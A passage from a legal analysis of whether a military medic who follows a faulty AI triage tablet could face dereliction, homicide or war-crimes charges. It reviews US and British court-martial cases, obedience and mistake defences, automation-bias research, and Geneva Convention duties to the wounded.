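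In August 1988, First Lieutenant Lawson was ordered to post road guides in pairs at four checkpoints along a desert route for a battalion moving at night, and to give a superior a list of their names. He set out two Marines short. He dropped two lance corporals, Key and Rother, at what he took to be the first checkpoint, began to doubt the location, and drove on with Key to the real one. He left Rother alone by a rock, about 200 yards from the main road and 400 yards from the checkpoint.

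Key and another Marine warned Lawson about splitting the pair, and he reminded them that he was senior. Lawson did not write down Rother's name or position. The recovery party missed Rother, and Lawson did not disclose that he had split the pair until Rother's company commander confronted him, more than 40 hours after he had posted the guides. Rother died of exposure, and searchers found his body in December.

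Prosecutors did not charge Lawson with causing the death. The court-martial convicted him of dereliction for splitting the pair, posting Rother off the route and failing to make the list. It also convicted him of disobeying an order and of unrelated drink-driving offences. His final sentence was 49 days' confinement, loss of all pay and dismissal from the Marine Corps.

On appeal, Lawson argued that courts should find an officer's tactical decisions criminal only if they were grossly negligent. He compared himself to a defence lawyer, because courts give considerable deference to a lawyer's trial tactics when a convicted client complains about them. Chief Judge Sullivan, writing for the Court of Military Appeals, rejected the comparison. Courts review a lawyer's choices to decide whether the client had a fair trial, whereas Congress created the offence of dereliction to make sure service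 members do their duty. Defence lawyers also have a constitutionally protected independence that officers lack.

Sullivan did allow for difficulty in another way, since a panel applying the simple negligence test must consider the nature and complexity of the duty as part of the circumstances. The panel in Lawson's case had heard about the stress and speed of the exercise. It had also heard Lawson confirm that he understood his duties, which were fairly simple.

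The test for the medic is therefore what a reasonably careful medic would have done with three casualties, little time and a tablet that shows no reasons for its advice. Under that test, many honest mistakes about who needed treatment most would not be offences, but skipping a simple step is much harder to excuse. Speaking to a casualty and feeling for a pulse at the wrist is more like posting guides in pairs than making a hard clinical judgement. If a unit makes this check quick enough to do under fire, it also becomes easier to prosecute a medic who leaves it out.

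*United States v. Blanks* (2018) kept this rule. An airman convicted of negligently failing to support his wife financially asked the highest US military court to overrule *Lawson* and the cases before it. Judge Ohlson, writing for a unanimous court, declined, reasoning that military law had recognised negligent dereliction since 1951, Congress had never changed it, and commanders needed it to hold people to their duties.

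Ohlson also relied on the offence's limited punishment, which he gave as three months' confinement and a partial loss of pay. That reason is weaker when the charge alleges a death, because the maximum then rises to 18 months' confinement and includes a bad-conduct discharge. A defence lawyer could argue that such a charge should require more than simple negligence. *Blanks* did not involve a death, so the court did not address that argument directly, but its other reasons would apply just as well.

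### The surgeon whose convictions did not stand

A court-martial convicted Donal Billig, head of heart surgery at the Navy's hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, of 18 counts of dereliction of duty, two of involuntary manslaughter and one of negligent homicide, and sentenced him to four years. In 1988 the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review set aside every conviction in *United States v. Billig*. Senior Judge Riley's opinion is the most useful American military decision for a medic because it deals with both unclear duties and medical technique.

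The derelictions concerned operations that Billig had performed without a supervising surgeon. Officially, he needed supervision until September 1983, but senior doctors had agreed informally that he could do "routine" operations alone. They later gave different accounts of who was supposed to decide which operations were routine. The hospital's leaders had approved the daily surgical schedule, which listed the supervisor for each operation. Riley could not find beyond reasonable doubt that Billig had failed in any duty, because the people who set his duties disagreed about what they were.

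The same could happen with a triage tablet. Suppose the written procedure requires a hands-on check, but the medical officer tells medics during training that the tablet is more reliable than they are, and everyone in the unit skips the check. A medic charged with dereliction could argue that the real duty was at best unclear.

In each of the three deaths, Billig was supervising another surgeon, Dr Haggerson. The prosecution mainly criticised the first operation because Billig had drained blood through the tip of the patient's heart, and the stitches around the drain later tore. Experts on both sides agreed that the method was acceptable, although riskier than the alternatives. Billig had used it hundreds of times and had a reason for choosing it. Riley declined to replace a surgeon's choice of an accepted technique with the court's own.

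The second patient died after the surgeons tied off a bleeding artery. Riley found that this was the only reasonable course, and one prosecution expert could not be sure that it was related to the death.

In the third case, nobody could establish why the patient had died. Prosecution witnesses blamed badly sewn grafts that starved the heart of blood. Defence experts blamed a dangerously high level of potassium, which can stop the heart. The autopsy had found the grafts open and intact. Riley held that a patient's death after an operation Billig had supervised was not enough on its own to make him criminally liable.

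Riley also criticised the prosecution for showing Haggerson's mistakes and then treating Billig as guilty of them because he was in charge. Riley wrote that a navy can remove a captain for an officer's error, but a court should convict the captain only for the captain's own conduct. The medical officer who supervises the medic has the same protection. To convict the officer, a prosecutor would need to show that the officer trained or supervised the medic negligently and that this contributed to the death.

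The trial judge had told the panel that any breach of the "standard of care" was negligence, although no witness could define the term. Riley worried that the panel had inferred negligence from the deaths. A panel that knows the comrade could have lived might judge a medic the same way, so the charge needs to identify what the medic should have done differently.

*Billig* has limits as a precedent. Riley expressed distaste for convicting doctors for simple negligence but left open whether the law allows it. Lawson's lawyers cited *Billig* five years later, and the higher court still applied the simple negligence standard "regardless of the nature of the duty or the status of the person". Riley's court also weighed the evidence for itself. Congress has since narrowed that power for offences from 2021 onwards, so a doctor convicted on similar evidence today would find it harder to win on appeal.

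### Failing to get help

A medic who cannot treat everyone may still be able to call for help. *United States v. McMurrin* shows how failing to call for help can become negligent homicide.

In July 2008 two young sailors took cocaine together near a naval base in Illinois. One of them then took heroin and almost immediately began losing consciousness. The other, McMurrin, thought about calling an ambulance but was afraid of getting into trouble. He had his friend driven to a hotel, laid him on the grass and later dragged him behind some bushes. McMurrin joined a party upstairs and lied about where his friend was. He went back to check several times, and eventually found that his friend had stopped breathing.

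The first court-martial acquitted McMurrin of involuntary manslaughter but convicted him of negligent homicide. In *United States v. McMurrin*, Judge Price (2010) set that conviction aside because McMurrin had no notice that he had to answer the lesser charge, which, unlike manslaughter, requires harm to discipline or discredit to the forces. Prosecutors who want both options now need to charge both offences, and they could do so against a medic. In *United States v. Rohlfs*, Chief Judge Daly (2025) reviewed a case in which a military judge had convicted on both as separate charges.

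Prosecutors tried McMurrin again, this time charging him with negligent homicide. The second court-martial convicted him, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. In *United States v. McMurrin*, Senior Judge Ward acknowledged that people generally have no duty to rescue others. But someone who takes charge of a helpless person must take reasonable care of them, and McMurrin had also made it harder for others to find his friend.

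A medic owes a casualty a duty even without taking charge of him in this way, because caring for casualties is the medic's job. *McMurrin* is useful for what it requires once a duty exists. If the radio works and the medic has a moment to use it, an expectant label does not justify staying silent about a living casualty, since a surgical team ten minutes away could change the label. A medic who is busy controlling another casualty's bleeding is in a very different position from McMurrin, who was drinking beer and had nothing more urgent to do.

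Ward judged McMurrin against a reasonable person rather than a reasonable person of his age, so a medic could not expect leniency for being 19. Training might still matter. In the 2010 appeal, Senior Judge Booker thought the evidence too weak to convict, partly because nobody had shown that McMurrin had any medical training or recognised how ill his friend was. That reasoning would count against a medic, who has learned what a strong pulse and clear speech mean.

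### Can a 70% chance of survival prove who caused the death?

If 100 casualties had the same wounds as the comrade, 70 would live with immediate care. If all 100 would die without care, there is a 70% chance that treatment would have saved the comrade and a 30% chance that he would have died anyway.

The true figure may be slightly lower. If ten of the 100 would have survived even without care, the comrade cannot have been one of them, because he died. Treatment would have saved 60 of the other 90, or about 67%. In general, if *p* is the chance of survival with care and *q* is the chance without it, the probability that care would have saved someone who died untreated is (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). This assumes that treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

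Either figure leaves almost a one in three chance that treatment would not have saved the comrade, which makes it hard for a criminal panel to be sure that it would have.

English law is fairly strict about proof that medical help would have saved the victim. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a woman died after taking drugs at a music festival, and her boyfriend had failed to get her medical help in time. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt help at 90%. The Court of Appeal quashed the boyfriend's manslaughter conviction because a 90% chance did not allow a jury to be sure that help would have saved her.

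American military law is more favourable to the prosecution. McMurrin argued that nobody had proved his friend would have lived if he had called an ambulance, but Ward rejected this as the test. The accused's conduct must have played a "material role" in the death, but need not be the only cause. Ward found that it had played such a role because paramedics were minutes away and could have reversed the effects of the heroin with plenty of time to spare. McMurrin had deprived his friend of "virtually any meaningful prospect for survival."

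A prosecutor could argue that the medic did the same to the comrade by taking away a 70% chance of survival. The defence would reply that there is a real possibility the comrade's wounds would have killed him anyway, in which case leaving him untreated played no role in his death. Booker made a similar point in the 2010 appeal, since McMurrin's friend had lethal amounts of both drugs in his body. No court has decided whether a 70% chance is enough under the "material role" test. The defence has the better argument if the percentage is the only evidence, because showing that the comrade lost a chance of survival does not prove that the loss caused his death.

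But the percentage, which describes a group of people with similar wounds, might not be the only evidence. An autopsy could show the man's own injuries. If it found a single bleeding artery in the leg and no other serious injury, a surgeon might testify that a tourniquet would certainly have saved him. The case on causation would fail if the autopsy instead found a severe brain injury that nobody had suspected.

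Weak proof of causation does not necessarily lead to an acquittal. A panel that is unsure whether the dereliction caused the death can strike that allegation from the charge and convict the medic of dereliction alone. For negligent dereliction, the maximum confinement then falls from 18 months to three months, and a punitive discharge is no longer available. The outcome in *Lawson* was similar, in that a Marine died but the conviction did not include causing his death.

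### The British offences

Under section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006, a member of the British forces commits an offence by performing a duty negligently or by failing, without reasonable excuse, to perform one. The maximum sentence is two years' imprisonment. Unlike Article 92, the section has no separate version of the offence for cases where someone dies, so the prosecution can secure a conviction without proving what caused the death.

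British service members are also subject to English criminal law wherever they serve, and a court-martial can try them for gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove that the accused negligently breached a duty of care owed to the victim, and that the breach caused or significantly contributed to the death. It must also prove that, at the time of the breach, it was reasonably foreseeable that the breach would create a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the conduct was bad enough to count as a crime. English law has no general equivalent of negligent homicide, so causing a death through simple negligence is usually not homicide unless the accused was driving.

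*R v Rose* (2017) limits what the prosecution can treat as foreseeable. In February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test. She failed to examine the backs of his eyes properly, so she missed a swelling that was a sign of fluid building up in his brain. He died five months later. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

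The court accepted that Rose had breached her duty. But the boy had seemed well, and the danger would have become obvious only if she had done the examination she missed. The jury had to judge foreseeability by what a reasonably competent optometrist would have known at the time of the breach, excluding what a proper examination would have revealed.

This helps a medic who fails to check the comrade's sensor when nothing looks wrong, because only the check would have revealed the fault. But Vincent, in *Rose*, showed no sign of being in danger, whereas a casualty with an expectant label is obviously in danger of death. The medic could not see that treatment might save him. The court in *Rose* did not have to decide whether the obvious danger is enough. A prosecutor would argue that it is. The defence would reply that the foreseeable risk has to come from the medic's breach, and that on the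 information available, leaving this man made no difference.

*Rose* does not help the medic when the comrade is talking and has a strong pulse, because those facts are apparent without a further check.

One objection to *Rose* is that it can favour a professional who never looks over one who looks and misreads the result. Section 15 partly addresses this for the armed forces, because a British medic who ignores a mandatory check may have a complete defence to manslaughter but still be guilty of performing a duty negligently. That offence does not depend on foreseeing a death.

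### The charges in each variant

The table applies the American offences to the four variants that concern the medic's own choice, assuming that the medic knew the unit's rules and was not under direct fire.

| Variant | Dereliction of duty | Negligent homicide or involuntary manslaughter |
|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | Unlikely, unless the rules required a hands-on check and the medic had time for it | Very unlikely, because a careful medic would probably have made the same choice |
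| Visible warning sign | A strong case if the medic had time to look again and did not | Negligent homicide is possible if the evidence on causation is better than a bare 70%; manslaughter would need something worse, such as ignoring repeated calls for help |
| Ordered reliance | Weak, because the order limited what the medic was allowed to do; obedience may also be a defence | Weak for the same reason, but stronger if the medic could see that the label was wrong |
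| Override | Unlikely if the medic examined the patient and had a clinical reason; possible if the medic ignored the tablet without looking | Possible only if the override was careless and following the advice would have saved the patient |

*Billig* is the best authority for a medic who overrides the tablet's advice after examining the patient. If other competent medics would have accepted the choice, a court should be reluctant to treat it as a crime merely because the advice turned out to be right.

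If the unit has forbidden overrides, a medic who acts on their own examination instead of the tablet's advice risks a charge of failing to obey a lawful order. This is a separate offence under Article 92, with a maximum of six months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The prosecution would not have to prove negligence or harm, so the charge would be easier to prove than any charge for following the tablet.

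### Where would a duty to check the tablet come from?

Dereliction requires a duty, which under the Manual can come from a treaty, a statute, a regulation, a lawful order, a standard operating procedure or a custom of the service. A duty that someone has set for themselves doesn't count, so a medic who always squeezes the chest sensor out of personal habit, to make sure it is attached, commits no offence by forgetting once.

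Custom can be unwritten, but it takes time to develop, and medics have not used triage software long enough to have settled customs about it. In practice, a duty to check the tablet would have to appear in a service regulation, a written order, the unit's standard operating procedures or the treatment protocols that the medical officer issues under such an order.

Training slides and the developer's user manual can help to prove that a medic should have known about a duty, but they do not obviously create one unless an order or procedure requires medics to follow them. If a warning about loose sensors appears only on page 60 of the developer's manual, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the medic had a military duty to follow it.

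The wording of an instruction also affects whether it can support a charge. Lawson's orders told him how many guides to post, where to post them and what to write down, whereas Billig's privileges depended on the word "routine", which his superiors understood differently. An instruction to "use clinical judgement when reviewing outputs" is closer to Billig's situation. A rule that would support a charge might tell medics to speak to every casualty marked expectant and feel for a pulse before moving on, unless they are under fire or controlling another casualty's bleeding. It would also have to agree with the unit's other instructions, because requiring a medic to check every label has very little purpose if the medic may not change one.

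Prosecutors could avoid some of these problems by leaving the tablet out of the charge. Medics already have duties to assess casualties and keep reassessing them, and a unit's medical procedures may be specific enough to support a charge. If the comrade is talking and has a strong pulse, the prosecutor can allege that the medic failed to reassess a living patient.

A written rule about the tablet matters most when there is no warning sign. A medic who sees nothing wrong has probably committed no offence if the rules do not mention sensors, but could be guilty of negligent dereliction for skipping a two-second sensor check that the rules require. Such a rule might well have saved the comrade, and a unit that knows its sensors fail should have one in place. If it does not, investigators should ask whether the person responsible for writing the procedures was derelict.

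## Is "the system told me to" a defence?

A medic charged over the comrade's death will probably cite the tablet's advice as a defence. The medic might argue that the advice was an order, that it caused an honest mistake about the comrade's condition, that the medic lacked the skill to do better, or that anyone would have trusted it. American military law has rules on orders, mistakes and lack of skill, but none on trusting a machine, so a defence lawyer would have to make that last argument under the ordinary test of reasonable care.

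### Can a tablet give an order?

Software cannot give an order. Under the Department of Defense's wording of the offence of disobeying an ordinary order, the prosecution must prove that "a member of the armed forces" issued the order. A medic who accepts an expectant label therefore cannot claim to have been following an order, and rejecting the label is not disobedience.

A commander can order medics to use the triage tablet, but the medic's freedom to disagree with it depends on how the order is worded. A medic ordered to carry the tablet and read its output may still disagree with it, while one ordered to treat casualties in the sequence on the screen may not. Regulations that only give general guidelines or advice may not be enforceable. If the unit's policy describes the tablet as an aid to judgement, the medic probably commits no offence by departing from its advice, but also cannot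 use that advice as an excuse.

Service members must obey lawful orders, and they usually have to decide on the spot which orders are lawful. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals repeated the usual rule that a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and that a subordinate disobeys such an order at their own peril. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. An order is also unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution, federal law or a lawful order from higher up, or if the person who gave it lacked the authority to do so.

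An order to follow the tablet has an obvious military purpose, because it gives inexperienced medics a quick and consistent answer. The order is a bad one if the sensors often fail, but that alone doesn't make it unlawful. A better argument that it is unlawful is that it conflicts with a higher order. If the service's own protocols require medics to keep reassessing expectant casualties, a unit commander has no power to cancel that requirement.

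A medic who obeys an unlawful order may still have a defence. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, acting under orders is a defence to any offence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In *United States v. Smith* (C.A.A.F. 2010), which concerned an Army dog handler at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the highest US military court confirmed that the prosecution must disprove this defence beyond reasonable doubt. The court also approved the trial judge's decision to let the panel decide whether an ordinary person would have known that orders to use the dog on one detainee were unlawful.

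These rules favour obedience. A medic who disobeys an order has to be right that it is unlawful, which a judge will decide later, while one who obeys only has to avoid an obvious legal mistake.

English criminal law has no general defence of superior orders. A British medic could still rely on an order as part of the circumstances, since a court deciding whether the medic was negligent has to consider what the medic was free to do.

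At the International Criminal Court, obeying an order relieves a person of responsibility for a war crime only if they were legally obliged to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. This rule is in Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the court. Britain is a party to the treaty, but the United States is not.

### Medical ethics and the duty to obey

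Medical workers have a protection from orders that other service members lack, under Article 16 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article forbids punishing anyone for medical activities compatible with medical ethics, whoever benefits from them. It also forbids compelling people engaged in medical activities to act against medical ethics or to refrain from what those ethics require. The article does not mention licences, so it should cover an enlisted medic.

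Britain has ratified the protocol, but the United States has only signed it. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross treated the core of Article 16 as binding on every state. An American judge would more likely start with the Manual's test of lawfulness.

Even where Article 16 applies, it does not let a medic ignore a triage rule just because they dislike it. Every triage protocol restricts individual judgement, and doctors accept this because consistent rules can save more people. The medic has a much stronger claim if they have examined the comrade and found him treatable, are free to treat him, and have no one else in greater need. An order to leave him would then have no medical justification, and punishing the medic for treating him would be hard to reconcile with the article. A prosecutor would reply that the punishment was for breaking a rule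 about the tablet, not for giving care.

### "I thought he was beyond saving"

Under the Manual, a mistake can be a defence if the accused would have been innocent had the facts been as they believed. Whether the mistake must also be reasonable depends on the charge.

An honest mistake is a defence when the offence requires intent or actual knowledge. A medic charged with wilfully neglecting the comrade could argue that they honestly believed the label, even if unreasonably. For negligent dereliction or negligent homicide, the mistake must also be reasonable. The defence adds little in those cases, because a medic who made a reasonable mistake was not negligent.

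The mistake must also explain the whole failure. Suppose the medic wrongly but reasonably believes that the comrade is expectant and treats someone else. That belief excuses the first choice, but if the medic then has nothing else to do for 20 minutes, it does not excuse ignoring the comrade, because the duty to reassess him continues. A medic who thought the "expectant" label ended that duty has made a mistake about the law. Such a mistake is not normally a defence, but it could defeat a charge of wilful dereliction by showing that the medic did not know of the duty.

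Article 32 of the Rome Statute gives more protection to someone who trusted the system's advice too readily. A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the state of mind that the crime requires, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Since war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, a careless but sincere belief could lead to an acquittal. However, the more unreasonable the belief, the harder it is to persuade judges that the defendant held it.

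### Lack of skill

The ineptitude rule protects a person who tries to do a duty but isn't able to. In *United States v. Powell* (1991), which Wilson (2025) quotes in *Supplement to Petition for Grant of Review*, the Court of Military Appeals said that whether the rule applies depends on the duty, the abilities and training of the person performing it, and the circumstances. Someone who had both the ability and the opportunity to do the job properly cannot use the rule.

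Wilson represents Staff Sergeant Onetera Nelson, an Air Force public health technician. In 2024 a court-martial convicted Nelson of negligent dereliction for failing to update inspection folders and for marking five inspections complete without a supervisor's review. Her sentence was a reprimand. On appeal, Wilson argued that Nelson's mental health problems had left her unable to keep up, and that the judge should have instructed the panel on ineptitude. In October 2025 the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the convictions in *United States v. Nelson* because her trial lawyer had not objected to the judge's instructions.

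The dispute then went to the highest US military court. Government lawyers argued that ineptitude simply means the prosecution has failed to prove negligence, and is not a separate defence. Wilson (2026), in *Reply Brief on Behalf of Appellant*, argued that it is a separate defence, which a judge would have to explain to the panel without being asked. A medic's lawyer can avoid the problem by asking the judge for that instruction.

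Triage software could make this argument more common. A medic who has spent a year sorting casualties by tablet may have little practice doing it by hand, and might be slow or clumsy when the tablet fails. Training records would show whether the unit ever taught the skill and how recently the medic used it.

Ineptitude is a weak defence for a medic who ignored a comrade who was talking, because noticing speech takes no special skill. A medic who tells a court-martial "I wasn't capable of doing this" also gives the Navy's reviewers a reason to stop them treating patients.

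### Would anyone have trusted the tablet?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers have measured it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice or by using cases that real software got wrong.

For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, software scored how likely each condition was, and the researchers compared decisions on the conditions the software tended to get wrong.

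Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong scores. With the wrong scores, they failed to give treatment in 41% of decisions where it was needed, up from 31%, and gave it in 55% of decisions where it was not needed, up from 40%. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than doctors, and by ten points among doctors. Medics have less training than either group. The researchers had too few participants to test the difference between the two groups formally, and they found a fault in the survey's selection procedure after collecting the data.

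This experiment did not test explanations, but several of the same researchers had tested them in 2023 with 457 clinicians and a similar task. Deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was too small to rule out chance.

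A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment had no comparison with unaided readers, so part of the gap reflects how much the correct suggestions helped.

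Other results are milder. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. AI help turned 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) from right to wrong, but it also cut their most common error from 88 cases to 21.

Battlefield conditions would probably increase the influence of AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that AI advice influenced participants more under time pressure, while those who reported more professional experience relied on it less. The stated source of the advice may matter less than one would expect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming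 from an AI or a human.

### Is a common mistake a reasonable one?

The defence would argue that if trained clinicians in quiet rooms follow bad advice, a court can't fairly expect better from a medic under pressure. It would add that trusting a tool that is usually right is sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level achieved without AI.

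People also do not easily learn when to stop trusting an algorithm. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians feedback showing that an AI had sorted fictitious patients wrongly, but the physicians struggled to learn from it. Triage also goes wrong without software. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates between 14.5% and 33% in civilian hospitals, and few people would call all of those errors negligent.

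The prosecution would answer that a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 civil case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs liable, because a whole industry can fall below reasonable care.

A prosecutor could also use the experiments to show that deference isn't inevitable. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians shown wrong scores made about 12 more wrong decisions per 100 than they did alone, but still got about four-fifths as many right. In real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's report and the notes of physicians who did not, though it did not test deliberately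 wrong advice.

The prosecution has the stronger argument when the comrade is talking and has a strong pulse. Mammograms and X-rays are hard to check, and none of the experiments that gave people wrong advice involved a patient who could answer a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The fact that most people make a mistake on a difficult image is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a check that takes two seconds.

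The experiments can still help the medic by explaining why a conscientious person missed something obvious, which might reduce a sentence or persuade a panel that the failure was not wilful or culpable. They also show that over-reliance is foreseeable, so the people who issued the tablet should have prepared medics for it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A unit could train medics to decide first by having them speak to each casualty before looking at the screen.

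### When orders forbid an override

In the ordered reliance variant, overrides are forbidden and the radio is down. Suppose the medic examines his comrade anyway, finds a strong pulse and thinks the man could live.

If the medic obeys and the comrade dies, a prosecutor could charge negligent dereliction or negligent homicide. The medic would rely on the obedience defence, and a court would first have to decide what the order covered. An order not to change the label or the sequence of treatment covers going to another casualty first, but not failing to recheck the comrade, failing to keep trying the radio, or sitting idle beside him once the others are stable.

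The next issue is whether an ordinary person would have known that the order was unlawful. They probably would not have known while the other two casualties needed help, because the medic had to leave someone and the commander had chosen a method for deciding whom. The unlawfulness becomes much more obvious if the medic has nothing else to do and obeying would mean watching a treatable man die. Before that point, most medics who obeyed would have a good defence.

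If the medic disobeys and treats the comrade, the charge is failure to obey a lawful order. The prosecution must prove that the medic actually knew of the order, which is easy if the medic signed for it before the patrol. If a general in command issued it as a general order, the prosecution doesn't have to prove knowledge, and the maximum punishment rises to two years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge. In Britain, breaking a standing order carries up to two years' imprisonment.

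The medic's best argument is that the order did not apply. If an order requires a medical officer's agreement but has no provision for a broken radio, the medic could reasonably read it as applying only when communications are normal. The medic could also argue that the order conflicted with higher medical protocols. Duress is a weaker defence because, although it can cover someone who breaks a rule out of a reasonable fear that an innocent person will otherwise die immediately, American military courts have generally applied it to threats made by other people rather than to the danger from a wound.

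Good motives are not enough to excuse disobedience. In 1994 Captain Lawrence Rockwood, an American intelligence officer in Haiti, left his post without permission and went to inspect a prison because he feared for the inmates' lives. He argued that international law justified his actions. A court-martial convicted him, and the highest US military court upheld the conviction in 1999. The medic has a stronger case, because the comrade is a patient in front of the medic and treating him is the medic's job. But Rockwood's case shows how reluctant courts are to let subordinates weigh orders against humanitarian aims.

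A medic can therefore face a charge either way. In practice, a commander might not want to prosecute a medic who saved a comrade's life. But the commander who signed the order may have an early say in whether to punish the medic for breaking it.

The medic may be able to reduce both risks by leaving the label unchanged, recording the disagreement, treating the casualties the tablet ranks higher, and then treating the comrade at the first opportunity. Whether that counts as an override depends on the order's wording. Treatment may also come too late for the comrade, whose 70% chance depended on immediate care. A commander could remove most of the problem by adding one sentence to the order that lets medics act on their own examination when they cannot reach a medical officer.

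### What the tablet's records could prove

A tablet may keep a more detailed record of the medic's decision than any witness could. The same kind of record can help either side:

| Record | How it could help the prosecution | How it could help the medic |
|---|---|---|
| Times | The medic accepted the label in one second, then had four free minutes | The medic was treating another casualty's bleeding throughout |
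| Sensor readings | The signal kept dropping out and the screen showed a warning | The readings were false but steady and plausible |
| Confidence display | The screen showed 55% confidence in "expectant" | The screen showed 98%, or no figure at all |
| The medic's earlier overrides | The medic had corrected loose sensors before, so knew that they fail | The medic overrode the tablet when there was reason to, so did not follow it blindly |
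| The unit's earlier overrides | Other medics regularly caught the same fault | Nobody ever overrode it, or the commander reprimanded those who did |

Earlier overrides matter particularly because they can change the degree of fault. A medic who has never seen a sensor fail might be negligent for not checking one. A medic who has reattached six loose sensors that month, notices another hanging off a comrade's chest and leaves it there looks closer to reckless. Medics who know this may be reluctant to record overrides. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives them another reason for caution, reporting research that suggests doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

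A confidence display is useful evidence only if people understand it. Jabbour and colleagues also tested a version of their software that hid its wrong scores and showed clinicians a message that the model deferred to them. Unnecessary treatment fell back to about its normal level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong. A tablet that showed "no reliable signal" for the comrade might not have saved him, and a prosecutor should not assume that a careful medic would have read those words as an instruction to check.

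The log should be fairly easy to admit as evidence. In *United States v. Blazier* (2010), a case about drug tests, the highest US military court held that raw machine output is not a statement by a witness, so the usual objections to second-hand testimony do not apply. The side using the log must still show that it is genuine and that the device recorded accurately. That is awkward for a prosecutor who argues that the device was faulty.

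The log can show that the screen was on, but not that the medic was looking at it. Unless the tablet recorded sound, the log will not show that the comrade was talking either. The other casualties may be the only witnesses to what the medic saw and heard.

The medic may also have trouble obtaining the log if the developer holds it or the tablet overwrites it after each patrol. If lost evidence is essential to a fair trial and has no adequate substitute, the Manual requires the judge to try to remedy the loss, and to halt the case if no remedy works. This does not apply if the side asking for the evidence could have prevented the loss. A defence lawyer should therefore ask the unit and the developer to preserve the data as soon as an investigation begins.

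## When is leaving a casualty untreated a war crime?

Leaving a casualty untreated can be a war crime when someone with a duty and the ability to treat him withholds treatment to make him die or suffer, or knowing that he will. A medic who makes an honest mistake about who needs help first does not commit a war crime. War-crimes law is therefore of little use in the faulty-sensor case, where the likely failing is carelessness. It matters much more in the variant where someone has set the software to rank enemy wounded last.

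### What armies owe the wounded

The main duties come from the *Geneva Convention (I) on Wounded and Sick in Armed Forces* (1949), or First Geneva Convention, which binds both the United States and Britain. Article 12 requires each side to care for the wounded in its power without discriminating by nationality, race, political opinion or similar criteria. It forbids wilfully leaving them without medical care and states that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment." Article 15 also requires both sides to search for and collect the wounded without delay.

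Most of the convention applies only to wars between states. Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions, covers other armed conflicts, such as civil wars. It requires humane treatment of anyone who is out of the fighting and states that the wounded and sick "shall be collected and cared for."

Additional Protocol I sets more detailed rules for wars between states. Article 10 requires care "to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay", and allows no distinction between patients except on medical grounds. Article 11 protects people in the power of the opposing side from any unjustified act or omission that endangers their health.

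These rules protect an enemy fighter once he is out of the fight. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, a person counts as wounded or sick if they need medical assistance and refrain from any act of hostility, so a wounded man who is still shooting does not qualify. The prisoner in the invented case meets both conditions.

### Is the expectant category lawful?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the duty to care for the wounded in a way that permits an army to mark a living man expectant and leave him untreated. Its commentary on the conventions, *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016), describes the duty as an "obligation of means". An army must make the effort that its situation allows, and does not break the law merely because a patient dies. The effort required depends on the danger, the supplies and the training of whoever is present, so a doctor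 must do more than a fighter who knows some first aid.

The same commentary requires that "care be dictated exclusively by the principles of triage". Those principles include the expectant category, which is for casualties whom the available treatment probably can't save. A medic who leaves such a casualty to treat someone who can be saved has a medical reason for the choice.

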